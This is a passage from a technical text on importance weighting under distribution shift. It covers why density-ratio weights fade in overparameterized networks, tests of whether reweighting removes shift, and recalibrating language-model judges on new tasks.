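In the simulation at the end of the previous case, neural networks did best without importance weights. For large networks, even exactly correct weights may barely change the trained model.

### When a model needs weights

As Shimodaira showed, a well-specified model needs no weights in large samples, because it can make the best prediction at every x at once. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, note that with unlimited data such a model reaches the best classifier with any fixed set of non-negative weights. (A flexible calibrator absorbs mild shift in much the same way in a later case.)

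A misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², weighting reduces the mean squared error in deployment from 0.089 to 0.0056, a factor of 16.

Deep networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. If a model brings the loss on every example to zero, the weighted sum of the losses is also zero, whatever the weights on the examples. Many models can do this, and the weights can then affect the result only by changing which of them training reaches.

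### The experiments of Byrd and Lipton

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They repeated each run with nine random starting points and tracked the share of test images the network classified as dogs.

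Early in training, that share followed the weights, but the differences later faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their random start. Taking a majority vote over the nine starts raised the first figure, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but changing the weights clearly didn't produce a very different classifier.

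The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. This delay may explain why weighting seemed to work in earlier studies. Lipton and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs in their CIFAR-10 experiments on label shift, whereas Byrd and Lipton found that test accuracy could take up to 200 epochs to settle.

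The weights may have had little effect only because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so Byrd and Lipton swapped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. A photograph that looks like a dog then has a 5% chance of being labelled a cat, and once cats have more than 19 times the weight of dogs, the best weighted prediction is "cat" for every photograph. The networks could still fit all the training labels, and the weights still had little effect on their predictions.

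Three common additions to training gave different results:

- L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also appeared to restore some of it. In a residual network the effect was still present after 1,000 epochs, but it vanished when they removed the normalization.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it.

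In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128:1. The predictions of the differently weighted networks converged after about 230 epochs. L2 regularization again restored some of the effect of the weights, but only when the two classes had equal numbers of training images.

All of these experiments weighted whole classes. Vo also tried covariate shift, by training networks to separate animals from vehicles while changing the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks. But test accuracy stayed at about 50% even for a control network trained without shift, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of weights based on the inputs also fades.

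### Why the weights stop mattering

An example with two training points shows the mechanism. Let there be a dog at x = 1 with weight w and a cat at x = −1 with weight 1. The model computes a score ax + b and predicts "dog" if it is positive. The margins, which measure how far each score is on the correct side of zero, are a + b for the dog and a − b for the cat. For confident correct predictions, the logistic loss is almost equal to exp(−margin), so the weighted loss is approximately

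w·exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

Any boundary between the two points classifies both correctly, and multiplying a and b by a larger number then always lowers the loss. Training therefore increases a without limit, while b settles at ½ log w. The decision boundary lies at

x = −b/a ≈ −log(w)/(2a)

As a grows, the boundary moves to 0, halfway between the points, whatever the value of w. If w = 256 and gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 with very small steps, the boundary is at −0.70 after one unit of training time, −0.27 after a thousand units and −0.16 after a million.

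The halfway point is the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the closest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. For any data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards this solution. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason why weights don't change it. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and copies don't move the closest points. The argument requires positive weights, since a weight of 0 removes the example and can change the solution.

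The effect of regularization follows from the same formula. If a penalty stopped a at 4 and left b alone, the boundary would stay at −0.69. If it stopped a at 8, the boundary would stay at −0.35. Dropout doesn't penalize large parameters, so a can keep growing. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the effect of batch normalization this way, because their normalized networks still had large parameters in the final layer. They also point out that the strength of the L2 penalty determines how much the importance weights count, but a developer can't work out the right strength from the density ratio.

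### How weights affect finite training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how quickly the weights lose their influence. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that after t steps the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

(log n + KL(s‖w) + M)/(γ log t)

Here γ is the maximum margin, the weights lie between 1/M and M before they are rescaled to sum to 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The list s gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and this share is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary. Through the numerator, the weights affect how fast training converges, but they don't change the boundary it converges to. Training converges fastest when the weights resemble s, which means emphasizing examples that are hard to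 classify. A density ratio emphasizes examples that are common in deployment, which may not be the hard ones.

If no linear classifier can separate the data, the weights have a lasting effect on the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples. This agrees with the classical result, since a linear classifier must then misclassify some examples.

For neural networks, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the deployment error. With high probability, and for any margin threshold γ, it is at most

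(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·[1 if example i has a margin below γ, otherwise 0] + a term of order √E_p[w²]/(γ√n)

plus a smaller term. They measure the margins after rescaling the network's parameters to a fixed size, and w here is the true density ratio, whatever weights the developer used in training. The factor √E_p[w²] also appeared in the bound of Cortes and colleagues.

A higher threshold makes the second term smaller but leaves more examples below it, each of which adds w(xᵢ)/n to the first term. If the training weights match the density ratio, training pushes the boundary away from the examples with large w, so the first examples to fall below the threshold tend to have small w and add little to the bound. Correct weights can therefore improve the bound for a network that stops training after finitely many steps. A better bound doesn't prove that the network itself is better, because the true error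 may be far below the bound.

### Stopping early

Since the weights matter most at the start, a developer can stop training before their effect fades. To study what the weights do in that period, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70. These figures are for the training examples.

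To explain the order, they analysed a simplified network, trained to minimize squared error, in which the features of each training example can take any values. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones (3.2 times as long at R = 10). Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make these times equal, but the final model is the same with or without them.

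Even if a network ignores the weights in training, they can help the developer decide when to stop training it. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out data. Early stopping improved test accuracy for weighted networks in their experiments.

### Changing the loss

The weights fade in the two-point example because the exponential function falls so fast that a small change in the margin cancels a large weight. Wang and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with one that falls like 1/margin when the margin is large. The weighted loss of the two points then becomes

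w/(a + b) + 1/(a − b)

Under gradient descent, the dog's margin grows like (6wt)^(1/3) and the cat's like (6t)^(1/3), so the ratio of the dog's margin to the cat's tends to the cube root of w. At w = 256, the boundary converges to −0.73 instead of 0.

Because of the cube root, the density ratio is also no longer the best weight. Wang and colleagues studied linear classifiers with far more parameters than examples, where one class had τ times as many training examples as the other but the two were equally common in deployment. The usual weight for the rare class is τ, but their guarantee of a low error requires a weight of about τ³. When the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8, even in cases where the new method's error goes to zero as the problem grows.

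They tested the loss on networks trained until they fitted every training example. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other had photographs of faces in four groups, the smallest with only 33 examples. The new loss made the weights effective on both datasets, and was up to 9 percentage points more accurate than the standard loss when both were weighted. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain. A competing loss designed for imbalanced classes did 2 points better on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning. The developer has to tune the new exponent, and weights raised to a power no longer convert training averages into deployment averages.

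### Changing the weights during training

Another idea is to update the weights as the network learns, for example by raising them for groups on which it currently does badly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that this alone doesn't solve the problem. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.)

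Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such set of parameters fits all the examples, so training converges to it if the training error goes to zero, even if the weights keep changing. They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. L2 regularization helps only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

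Dynamic importance weighting also updates the weights during training, but it needs a small set of labelled deployment examples to estimate them. Because these examples are labelled, the method can handle changes in inputs and labels together. For every small batch of training examples, it computes the current network's losses on the batch and on some deployment examples. It then uses kernel mean matching to find weights that make the batch's losses match the deployment losses, and takes a training step with those weights. Matching losses, or the network's internal features, avoids estimating a ratio over thousands of pixel values.

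Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made this faster in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*. Their version starts from each example's previous weight and typically makes a single small correction, instead of solving for the weights from scratch in every batch. It also works with KLIEP and least-squares fitting. On a set of clothing images in which half the classes had one fiftieth as many examples as the others, it cut the time per epoch from 23 seconds to about 7 or 8. Accuracy was between 76.9% and 77.9%, compared with 78.1% for the older version. Training on the 100 labelled deployment images alone gave 65.6%. The paper reports no result for unweighted training on this task, so the gain from the weights is unknown.

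The reported ImageNet gain came from an experiment in which 40% of the training labels were replaced by wrong ones. Unweighted training reached 57.7% accuracy, and the weighted versions reached 63.3% to 65.9% using 20,000 correctly labelled images. This case favours weighting because wrongly labelled examples don't occur in deployment. Their correct weight is therefore 0, while the correct weight for the others is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The results on fading weights assume positive weights, so they don't cover this case. The ImageNet gain therefore doesn't show that the method would work as well for a shift that only makes some examples rarer.

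### Dropping examples and retraining the last layer

The maximum-margin boundary can move when examples are removed, but not when they are repeated. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, dropping part of one class made networks predict the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not undo this. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size shrinks the training set, but Wang and colleagues found it a strong competitor to their own loss.

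A developer can also leave most of the network fixed and retrain only its last layer. The number of adjustable parameters is then often smaller than the number of examples, so the layer can't fit everything and the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for two bell-shaped classes and squared loss when the goal is to make the worse of the two class error rates as low as possible. If a share π of the examples belongs to the rare class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight is

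(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1)·δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. With plenty of data, δ is close to 0 and the two weights are nearly equal. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal. In this setting, weighting gave lower errors than dropping examples, especially when data were scarce.

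On photographs of faces and of vehicles, the larger weight worked better than the usual one when only 20 examples were available for retraining. To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate how many features the network really used, and their estimate was only two or three. With 1,000 face photographs, the usual weight was not the best either, perhaps because the retraining and test data differed slightly.

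### Choosing pretraining data by density ratio

Large models learn from collections so big that training usually stops long before they fit every example, so the argument about maximum margins need not apply. Developers can also use the ratio to decide which examples to include at all. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) does this for text. Given a large raw collection and a smaller sample of the kind of text the developer wants, the method proceeds as follows:

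1. Represent each document by the frequencies of its words and short word sequences.
2. Fit a simple distribution to these features in the raw collection (p) and another in the wanted text (q).
3. Give each raw document the weight q/p.
4. Draw the required number of documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The simple features make dividing two estimated densities manageable here, at the cost of ignoring any difference that word frequencies don't capture.

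Drawing without replacement avoids duplicates, but the collection may have too few documents of the kind the developer wants. Suppose 1% of a million documents are medical and the developer wants half of the selection to be medical. The weights are 50 for medical documents and about 0.51 for the rest. The collection has only 10,000 medical documents, so a selection of more than 20,000 can't be half medical. In a selection of 100,000, they make up at most a tenth.

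Later work mostly changes the features. *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling* (2024) adapts the vocabulary used to split text into pieces by adding pieces typical of the wanted text. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) replaces the word counts with features from a neural network to capture a document's wider context. Developers also select data with domain classifiers. *DsDm* (2024) describes a version in which logistic regression learns to distinguish the wanted text from the raw collection, and documents that look more like the wanted text are more likely to enter the training set.

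Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, weight the loss instead of selecting examples, and they need no sample from deployment. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. Its training makes the similarity between an image and a text approximate the logarithm of a density ratio, up to a constant:

(density of the image given the text)/(density of the image overall) ∝ exp(a × similarity)

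With the text "A photo of pets", the right-hand side gives each image a weight that reflects how much more common it would be among pictures of pets. This assumes that the prompt describes the deployment images well and that CLIP's training images resemble the new training set.

They used these weights to train a new CLIP model on captioned web images. After four to six epochs, it was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an unweighted model at recognizing pet breeds. Weighted models also did better on food and flowers.

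These weights were strongly flattened density ratios. CLIP's own value of a is close to 100, but Uchiyama and colleagues reduced it to 10 because larger values caused numerical overflow. Dividing a by 10 raises every weight to the power 0.1. If two images differ in similarity by 0.1, the full ratio gives one about 22,000 times the weight of the other, while the flattened ratio gives it 2.7 times the weight. Uchiyama and colleagues expect increasing a to improve the results further, but it would also shrink the effective sample size, possibly to a handful of images.

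## Case: testing whether reweighting has removed the shift

A developer can check estimated weights before relying on them. If the weights are right, the weighted training inputs should match the deployment inputs, and the developer can test this with unlabelled data alone. Correction also requires that the distribution of labels given inputs has stayed the same, and testing that requires some labelled deployment examples.

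Weights can pass the check on inputs and still give wrong answers. In the flu example, weighting on fever makes the July inputs match the January inputs exactly but leaves the share of feverish patients who have flu far too low.

### A permutation test that allows for the weights

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, test the hypothesis

q(x) ∝ r(x)·p(x)

for a function r that the tester fixes in advance. An ordinary permutation test can't check this, because it treats every way of dealing the pooled inputs into two groups as equally likely. If the weights are right but not constant, some divisions are likelier than others.

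Suppose the pool contains one training patient and one deployment patient from the hospital example, and we don't know which is which. One is younger (weight 0.4) and the other is older (weight 2.5). If the weights are right, the probability that the older patient is the deployment patient is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.4), or 86%. In a larger pool, the probability that a particular group of n_q inputs is the deployment sample is proportional to the product of their weights.

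The density ratio permutation test draws its shuffles with these probabilities. Since there are far too many divisions to list, it reaches them by swapping:

1. Pair training inputs with deployment inputs at random until the smaller sample runs out.
2. In each pair, let x be the input now in the training group and x′ the one in the deployment group. Swap them with probability r(x)/(r(x) + r(x′)).
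3. Repeat both steps S times.

An older patient in the training group therefore swaps places with a younger one in the deployment group 86% of the time, and the reverse swap happens 14% of the time. If r is constant, every swap has probability ½.

The test first runs S rounds from the real division to reach an intermediate one. It then starts H separate runs of S rounds from there, so the real data and the H shuffled versions are all S rounds from the intermediate division. The usual permutation p-value then keeps false alarms to 5% for any statistic, any sample size and any S. However, a small S reduces power because the shuffled data look too much like the real data. For inputs with only a few possible values, such as age groups, a computer can draw the shuffled counts without swapping.

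### The statistic and its power

The main statistic is a maximum mean discrepancy with weights on both samples. A training input gets the weight λr/(n_p/n_q + λr) and a deployment input gets 1/(n_p/n_q + λr), where λ puts r on the right scale. Up to a constant, the training weight is the relative density ratio with α equal to the share of deployment inputs in the pool, so it can't become extreme. Relative weights correct only part of a shift, but they work for this test because the deployment weights have the same denominator, so both weighted samples represent the same population if the hypothesis is true.

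A simpler method keeps each training input with a probability proportional to r and runs an ordinary two-sample test on what is left. Bordino and Berrett compared the two methods with 250 inputs from each population, training inputs from a standard normal distribution, and r(x) = exp(−4x²). In this setting, the simpler method keeps a third of the training inputs on average, and it detected departures from the hypothesis less often than the other method. Their simulations also suggest that departures are harder to detect when r is nearly constant.

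They proved that if r lies between two positive constants, the smallest departure their test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s + d)), where s is the smoothness of the departure and d is the number of input dimensions. No test can achieve a better rate. When s = 2, detecting a departure half as large takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in 20 dimensions.

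Running the test for a range of functions r shows which weights are consistent with the data. Bordino and Berrett did this with New York police records of people frisked on suspicion of carrying a weapon. For about 89,000 records from 2011 and 2012, the test did not reject the hypothesis that the odds of finding a weapon were 5 to 6 times as high for White people as for Black people. For about 2,400 records from 2015 and 2016, it did not reject ratios from 2 to 4.

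### When the weights are estimates

The 5% guarantee still holds if a developer estimates the weights from separate data and tests only whether those particular weights make the inputs match. A rejection then means that the weights are wrong, though perhaps only slightly.

An error in the weights causes false alarms when the developer is testing for something else, such as a change in the labels. Bordino and Berrett proved that the false alarm rate is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between n_q real deployment examples and n_q examples from the population that the estimated weights imply. This distance measures how well anyone could tell the two samples apart, so it increases with n_q. Suppose the weights imply a bell curve of the right width, but with a mean that is off by 0.02 standard deviations. The bound is then 9% with 25 deployment examples, 18% with 250 and 73% with 10,000.

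The bound covers the worst possible statistic, and sensible ones may do better. In one simulation, p was uniform between 0 and 1, the true ratio was 2x, and the test used 250 inputs from each population. The false alarm rate was 5% with the true ratio and between 5.5% and 9.5% with uLSIF weights estimated from 100 to 2,000 separate inputs. With logistic regression weights, it was 14% even at 2,000 inputs. Logistic regression fitted the log ratio as a straight line in x, but log(2x) is curved, so more data can't remove the error.

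The sample used to estimate the weights should therefore be much larger than the test sample. With 10,000 inputs for estimation, the test sample should be well below 1,600 in one dimension and well below 200 in three, under one set of smoothness assumptions with s = 2 and ignoring constants.

### Confirming that the inputs match

A test may fail to reject the weights because they are good or because the sample is too small to show that they are bad. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) instead requires evidence that the weights are good. Before monitoring starts, the developer fixes the weights, a list of features whose averages should match, and a tolerance for each.

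As deployment inputs arrive, the method updates an interval around each feature's deployment average. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true averages at every moment, so the developer can check after each input and stop at any time. The method confirms the weights once every interval lies within the tolerance around the weighted training average. If any true difference exceeds its tolerance, the method has at most a 5% chance of ever confirming the weights.

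In the hospital example, the weights imply that half of the deployment patients are older. If exactly half are, the simplest version of the method needs about 4,200 patients to confirm that share to within 5 percentage points and about 900 to confirm it to within 10. Checking ten such shares to within 5 points takes only about 4,700 patients. The method checks only the chosen features, so weights that balance age could still be wrong for blood pressure.

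Choi also multiplies together the weights of the deployment inputs as they arrive. This product tends to grow if the weighted training population is closer to deployment, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the unweighted one. But it can grow even when the weights remove only part of the shift. The average log weight in deployment is 0.27 for the exact hospital weights and 0.20 for the relative weights at α = ½ (rescaled to average 1). The product of the relative weights would therefore typically pass Choi's threshold of 20 after about 15 patients, although those weights correct the estimated error only about halfway, as shown earlier.

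### Comparing inputs and labels together

A developer who has labelled examples from both populations can test the covariate shift equation q(x, y) = w(x)·p(x, y). To do so, the developer weights each training pair by the density ratio at its input and compares the weighted pairs with the deployment pairs. The permutation test makes this comparison when r(x, y) is set to the estimated ratio ŵ(x).

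Lee and colleagues adapt the domain classifier. They train it on pairs (x, y), with each training pair's loss multiplied by ŵ(x), and measure its weighted accuracy on other pairs:

½ × (share of deployment pairs it labels "deployment") + ½ × (training average of ŵ(x) over pairs it labels "training", counting the others as 0)

If the weights are correct and the labels have not changed, every classifier scores 50% on average. In the flu example, a classifier that predicts "January" for patients with flu and "July" for the rest scores 57.9%. With the correct weights, about 90 labelled patients from each month would be enough to detect the change with 80% power, even though the weighted inputs match perfectly.

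*De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) builds on an earlier test by Hu and Lei that gives every pair (x, y) a score. For each combination of a training and a deployment example, that test records ŵ(x) if the training example has the lower score and 0 otherwise. If the weights are correct and the distribution of y given x has not changed, the average is ½ however the pairs are scored, so a poor scoring method only reduces the test's power. But errors in the weights can cause false alarms, so Chen and Lei add a term that cancels the leading effect of those errors.

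Bordino and Berrett compared these tests on diamond prices, after artificially shifting the inputs. With a sample size of 2,000 and weights from logistic regression, the permutation test detected an artificial change in the prices 72% of the time, with 3.5% false alarms. The corrected score test detected it 80% of the time, with 4% false alarms. With a more flexible model for the weights, the detection rates were 67% for the permutation test and 97% for the score test. The score test was therefore more powerful in both cases, even though the permutation test has an exact guarantee.

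### Why the data must be split

Testing weights on the same examples used to estimate them can make the correction look better than it is. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights that make the averages of the two samples match. A test on those samples would show a good match even if the weights had merely fitted chance differences between them. When the test concerns labels, the errors in the weights also depend on the test data, so the statistic no longer has the distribution that the test assumes.

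Lee and colleagues use 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% for the test, with cross-fitting. A developer with many unlabelled deployment inputs can instead use those to estimate w(x), which doesn't require labels, and keep all of the few labelled deployment examples for the test.

### How extreme weights destabilise the test

Lee and colleagues also showed how much these tests depend on overlap. They used ten features, and the two input populations were bell curves whose centres differed by one unit in four of the features. The earlier formula gives an effective share of 1.8%. In an easier version, they cut every feature off at −0.5 and 0.5, which raises the share to roughly three quarters. In both versions, the change to detect was 0.5 added to every label in one population. The table gives results for a sample size of 2,000.

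| Test | False alarms, good overlap | Changes detected, good overlap | False alarms, poor overlap | Changes detected, poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 6% | 99% | 2% | 9% |
| Weighted maximum mean discrepancy | 6% | 100% | 7% | 9% |
| Corrected score test | 4% | 99% | 6% | 67% |
| Generalized covariance measure (no weights) | 6% | 93% | 4% | 70% |

With poor overlap, the first two tests were almost useless because a few training pairs dominated the weighted average. The theory for the maximum mean discrepancy requires a limit on the average of w⁴, and that average is about 26 billion for these bell curves. Clipping makes the statistic steadier, but clipped weights no longer turn p into q, and that mismatch can itself cause the test to report a shift.

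The last test in the table predicts the label from the inputs, predicts which population each example came from, and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It does not use the weights, but it relies on good predictions and lost power in another simulation.

The method for estimating the ratio also affects the false alarm rate. On a superconductor dataset with 81 features, several tests, especially those based on classifiers, exceeded the 5% false alarm rate when the weights came from ordinary logistic regression. A more flexible version of logistic regression lowered the rate considerably.

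### When the assumption is untestable

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) warned that the covariate shift assumption is untestable and could lead to silent failures. Without any deployment labels, it is strictly true that the assumption is untestable. A change in how labels depend on inputs doesn't alter the distribution of the inputs themselves, so a test on unlabelled inputs that raises false alarms 5% of the time would detect such a change only 5% of the time. Failures can be silent because every check on the inputs can pass even when the assumption is false.

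The agenda also noted that other assumptions are often easier to test. Label shift, for instance, restricts the distribution of inputs. In the flu example, it requires the share of patients with a fever to stay between 10% and 90%, so a share of 95% would refute it, whereas covariate shift allows any share.

Labelled deployment examples can refute the covariate shift assumption but cannot prove it. If the inputs take only a few values, a developer can compare the training and deployment labels separately for each value. For continuous inputs, the impossibility result of Lee and colleagues still applies, so a useful test needs further assumptions.

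A developer may need to know only whether the model's errors have changed. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives a test that reduces each labelled example to one score, such as the size of the model's error. The test statistic is the largest gap between the weighted distribution of training scores and the unweighted distribution of deployment scores. A rejection means the weights are wrong, the distribution of labels given inputs has changed, or both. The test cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Such a change wouldn't bias the estimate of this model's error, but it could still mislead a developer who uses the weights to train another model.

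If the score is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the test compares two error rates. In the version of the hospital example where the labels also change, the weighted training data give an estimated error of 19%, but the true error is 29%. With plenty of training data, the test needs labels for about 130 randomly chosen deployment patients to detect this gap with 80% power. It would need about 510 to detect a gap of 5 points. The same 130 labels also give a direct estimate of the deployment error to within about 8 points, without any weights.

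## Case: recalibrating language-model judges on new tasks

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They can use that estimate to decide which answers to accept only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Judges tend to be overconfident, so developers fit a correction on labelled answers from one task. If they then use the judge on a new task without labels, the density ratio is an obvious way to adapt the correction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried this and found that it made no difference, although the effective sample size was close to its maximum.

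### Platt scaling and the Brier score

Platt scaling replaces a judge's score s with

g(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·log(s/(1 − s)) + b)))

where the developer chooses a and b to fit labelled answers. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, so it can make scores more or less extreme but can't move one across 0.5. If a is positive, neither method changes the order in which the judge ranks answers.

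The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are. It is the average of (g(s) − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer has a squared error of 0.81 on that answer, and one that assigns 0.5 to every answer has a Brier score of 0.25.

### The audit of 13 judges

The eight tasks have 40 questions each and include school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization, programming and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small language model answered every question. Fixed rules, such as matching a reference answer or running the code, determined which answers were correct, except that another small model graded the borderline cases in the summarization and misconception tasks.

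Afrin and Shihab tested each judge on every ordered pair of tasks and called each test a transfer. They fitted the correction on 24 answers from the first task, used 16 answers from the second task as the deployment sample, and measured the Brier score on the remaining 24 answers from the second task. They ran 1,176 transfers: 448 with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters, another 448 with answers from a second small model, and 280 with five stronger judges.

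To estimate the density ratio, they represented each question by the frequencies of its words and word pairs and trained a logistic regression to tell the 24 training questions from the 16 deployment questions. They converted its odds into weights, clipped the largest, and rescaled all the weights to average 1. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score compared with the judge's raw scores, and how often it made the score worse.

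| Method | Deployment labels | Change, first set of 448 | Made worse | Change, second set of 448 | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0 | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0 | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature scaling on seven tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |
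| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |

On the first set, Platt scaling gave an average Brier score of 0.362 with or without weights. On the second, weighting lowered it by 0.009. Fitting Platt scaling to 16 labelled answers from the new task improved on the raw scores by about 2.5 times as much as weighted Platt scaling did on the first set, and about 1.5 times as much on the second. EM prior correction, which assumes label shift, worsened the raw average score on both sets.

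Part of the best method's advantage comes from using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling, since temperature scaling did well even without deployment labels. Platt scaling had to fit two parameters on 24 answers, and in a fifth of cases it gave nearly the same output for every answer. The judges' raw scores were also very poor, with an average loss of 0.414 on the first set. Temperature scaling with 16 labels reduced this to 0.243, barely better than always answering 0.5, so much of the gain probably came from moving overconfident scores towards 0.5.

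Stronger judges started with better scores, and corrections fitted on another task made those scores worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge in the study, Platt scaling fitted on another task raised the Brier score from 0.232 by an average of 0.052. Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new task lowered the score by 0.052 and never made it worse, though this result covers one judge and 56 transfers.

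### Detecting a failed correction takes more labels than replacing it

Afrin and Shihab also looked for a warning sign that a correction would fail on a new task. One candidate was the difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers. On the first set, this difference had a correlation of 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling. On the second set, the correlation was 0.09.

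They then derived a test that uses labelled answers from both tasks to prove that a correction's calibration error exceeds a chosen tolerance. With 16 deployment labels, the test never rejected a correction, although that many labels were enough to fit a better one. Even in simulations with 1,024 labels per task, it detected only 13% of the failing corrections.

No method can guarantee a good correction from unlabelled answers alone. Suppose all deployment answers look the same and get the same score from the judge. The unlabelled data are identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct, so any method gives the same probability of correctness in both cases and is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

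### A control in which weighting must help

To check whether a programming error had caused the failure, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the records of 12 judges. In one, an answer was correct 75% of the time if its score was below the median and 25% of the time if it was above. Platt scaling can't represent this reversal because they required its slope a to be at least 0. They made high scores common in training and low scores common in deployment, with a density ratio proportional to exp(−6s). An unweighted model is then fitted mainly to high-scoring answers, most of which are wrong, so it underestimates how often the low-scoring answers that dominate deployment are correct.

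| Shift | No weights | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, Platt scaling misspecified | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift, realistic labels | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Labels given scores reversed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The figures are Brier scores in deployment, and the estimated correction in the third row is EM. In the first row, estimated weights worked as well as exact ones. In the second row, Platt scaling fitted the relation between scores and labels well enough that weighting made no difference, much like Shimodaira's well-specified case.

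The first row shows that weighting can work when the shift depends on a single number and there are 200 training examples. The real transfers had 24 training examples and used a density ratio based on thousands of possible words.

### Why the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24

The domain classifier separated the two tasks with a median AUC of 1.0, which suggests that they barely overlap. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which normally suggests that weighting lost almost no information.

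An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose the classifier gives three training questions probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.0012 of coming from deployment. The odds identity multiplies the odds by 24/16 = 1.5.

| Question | Probability of deployment | Weight | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00150 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00165 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00180 | 1.09 |

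The weights are all tiny, so none of these questions resembles the deployment data. Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides this, and the effective sample size is 2.98 out of 3. Training with these weights is almost the same as training without weights.

The gap shows up in the average weight before rescaling, as it did in the earlier example where a training sample missed half of the deployment population. The average here is 0.00165, which would mean that training covers less than 0.2% of deployment if the weights were exact.

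The effective sample size can also be checked against the classifier. For any region T of inputs, exact weights satisfy

effective share ≤ p(T)/q(T)²

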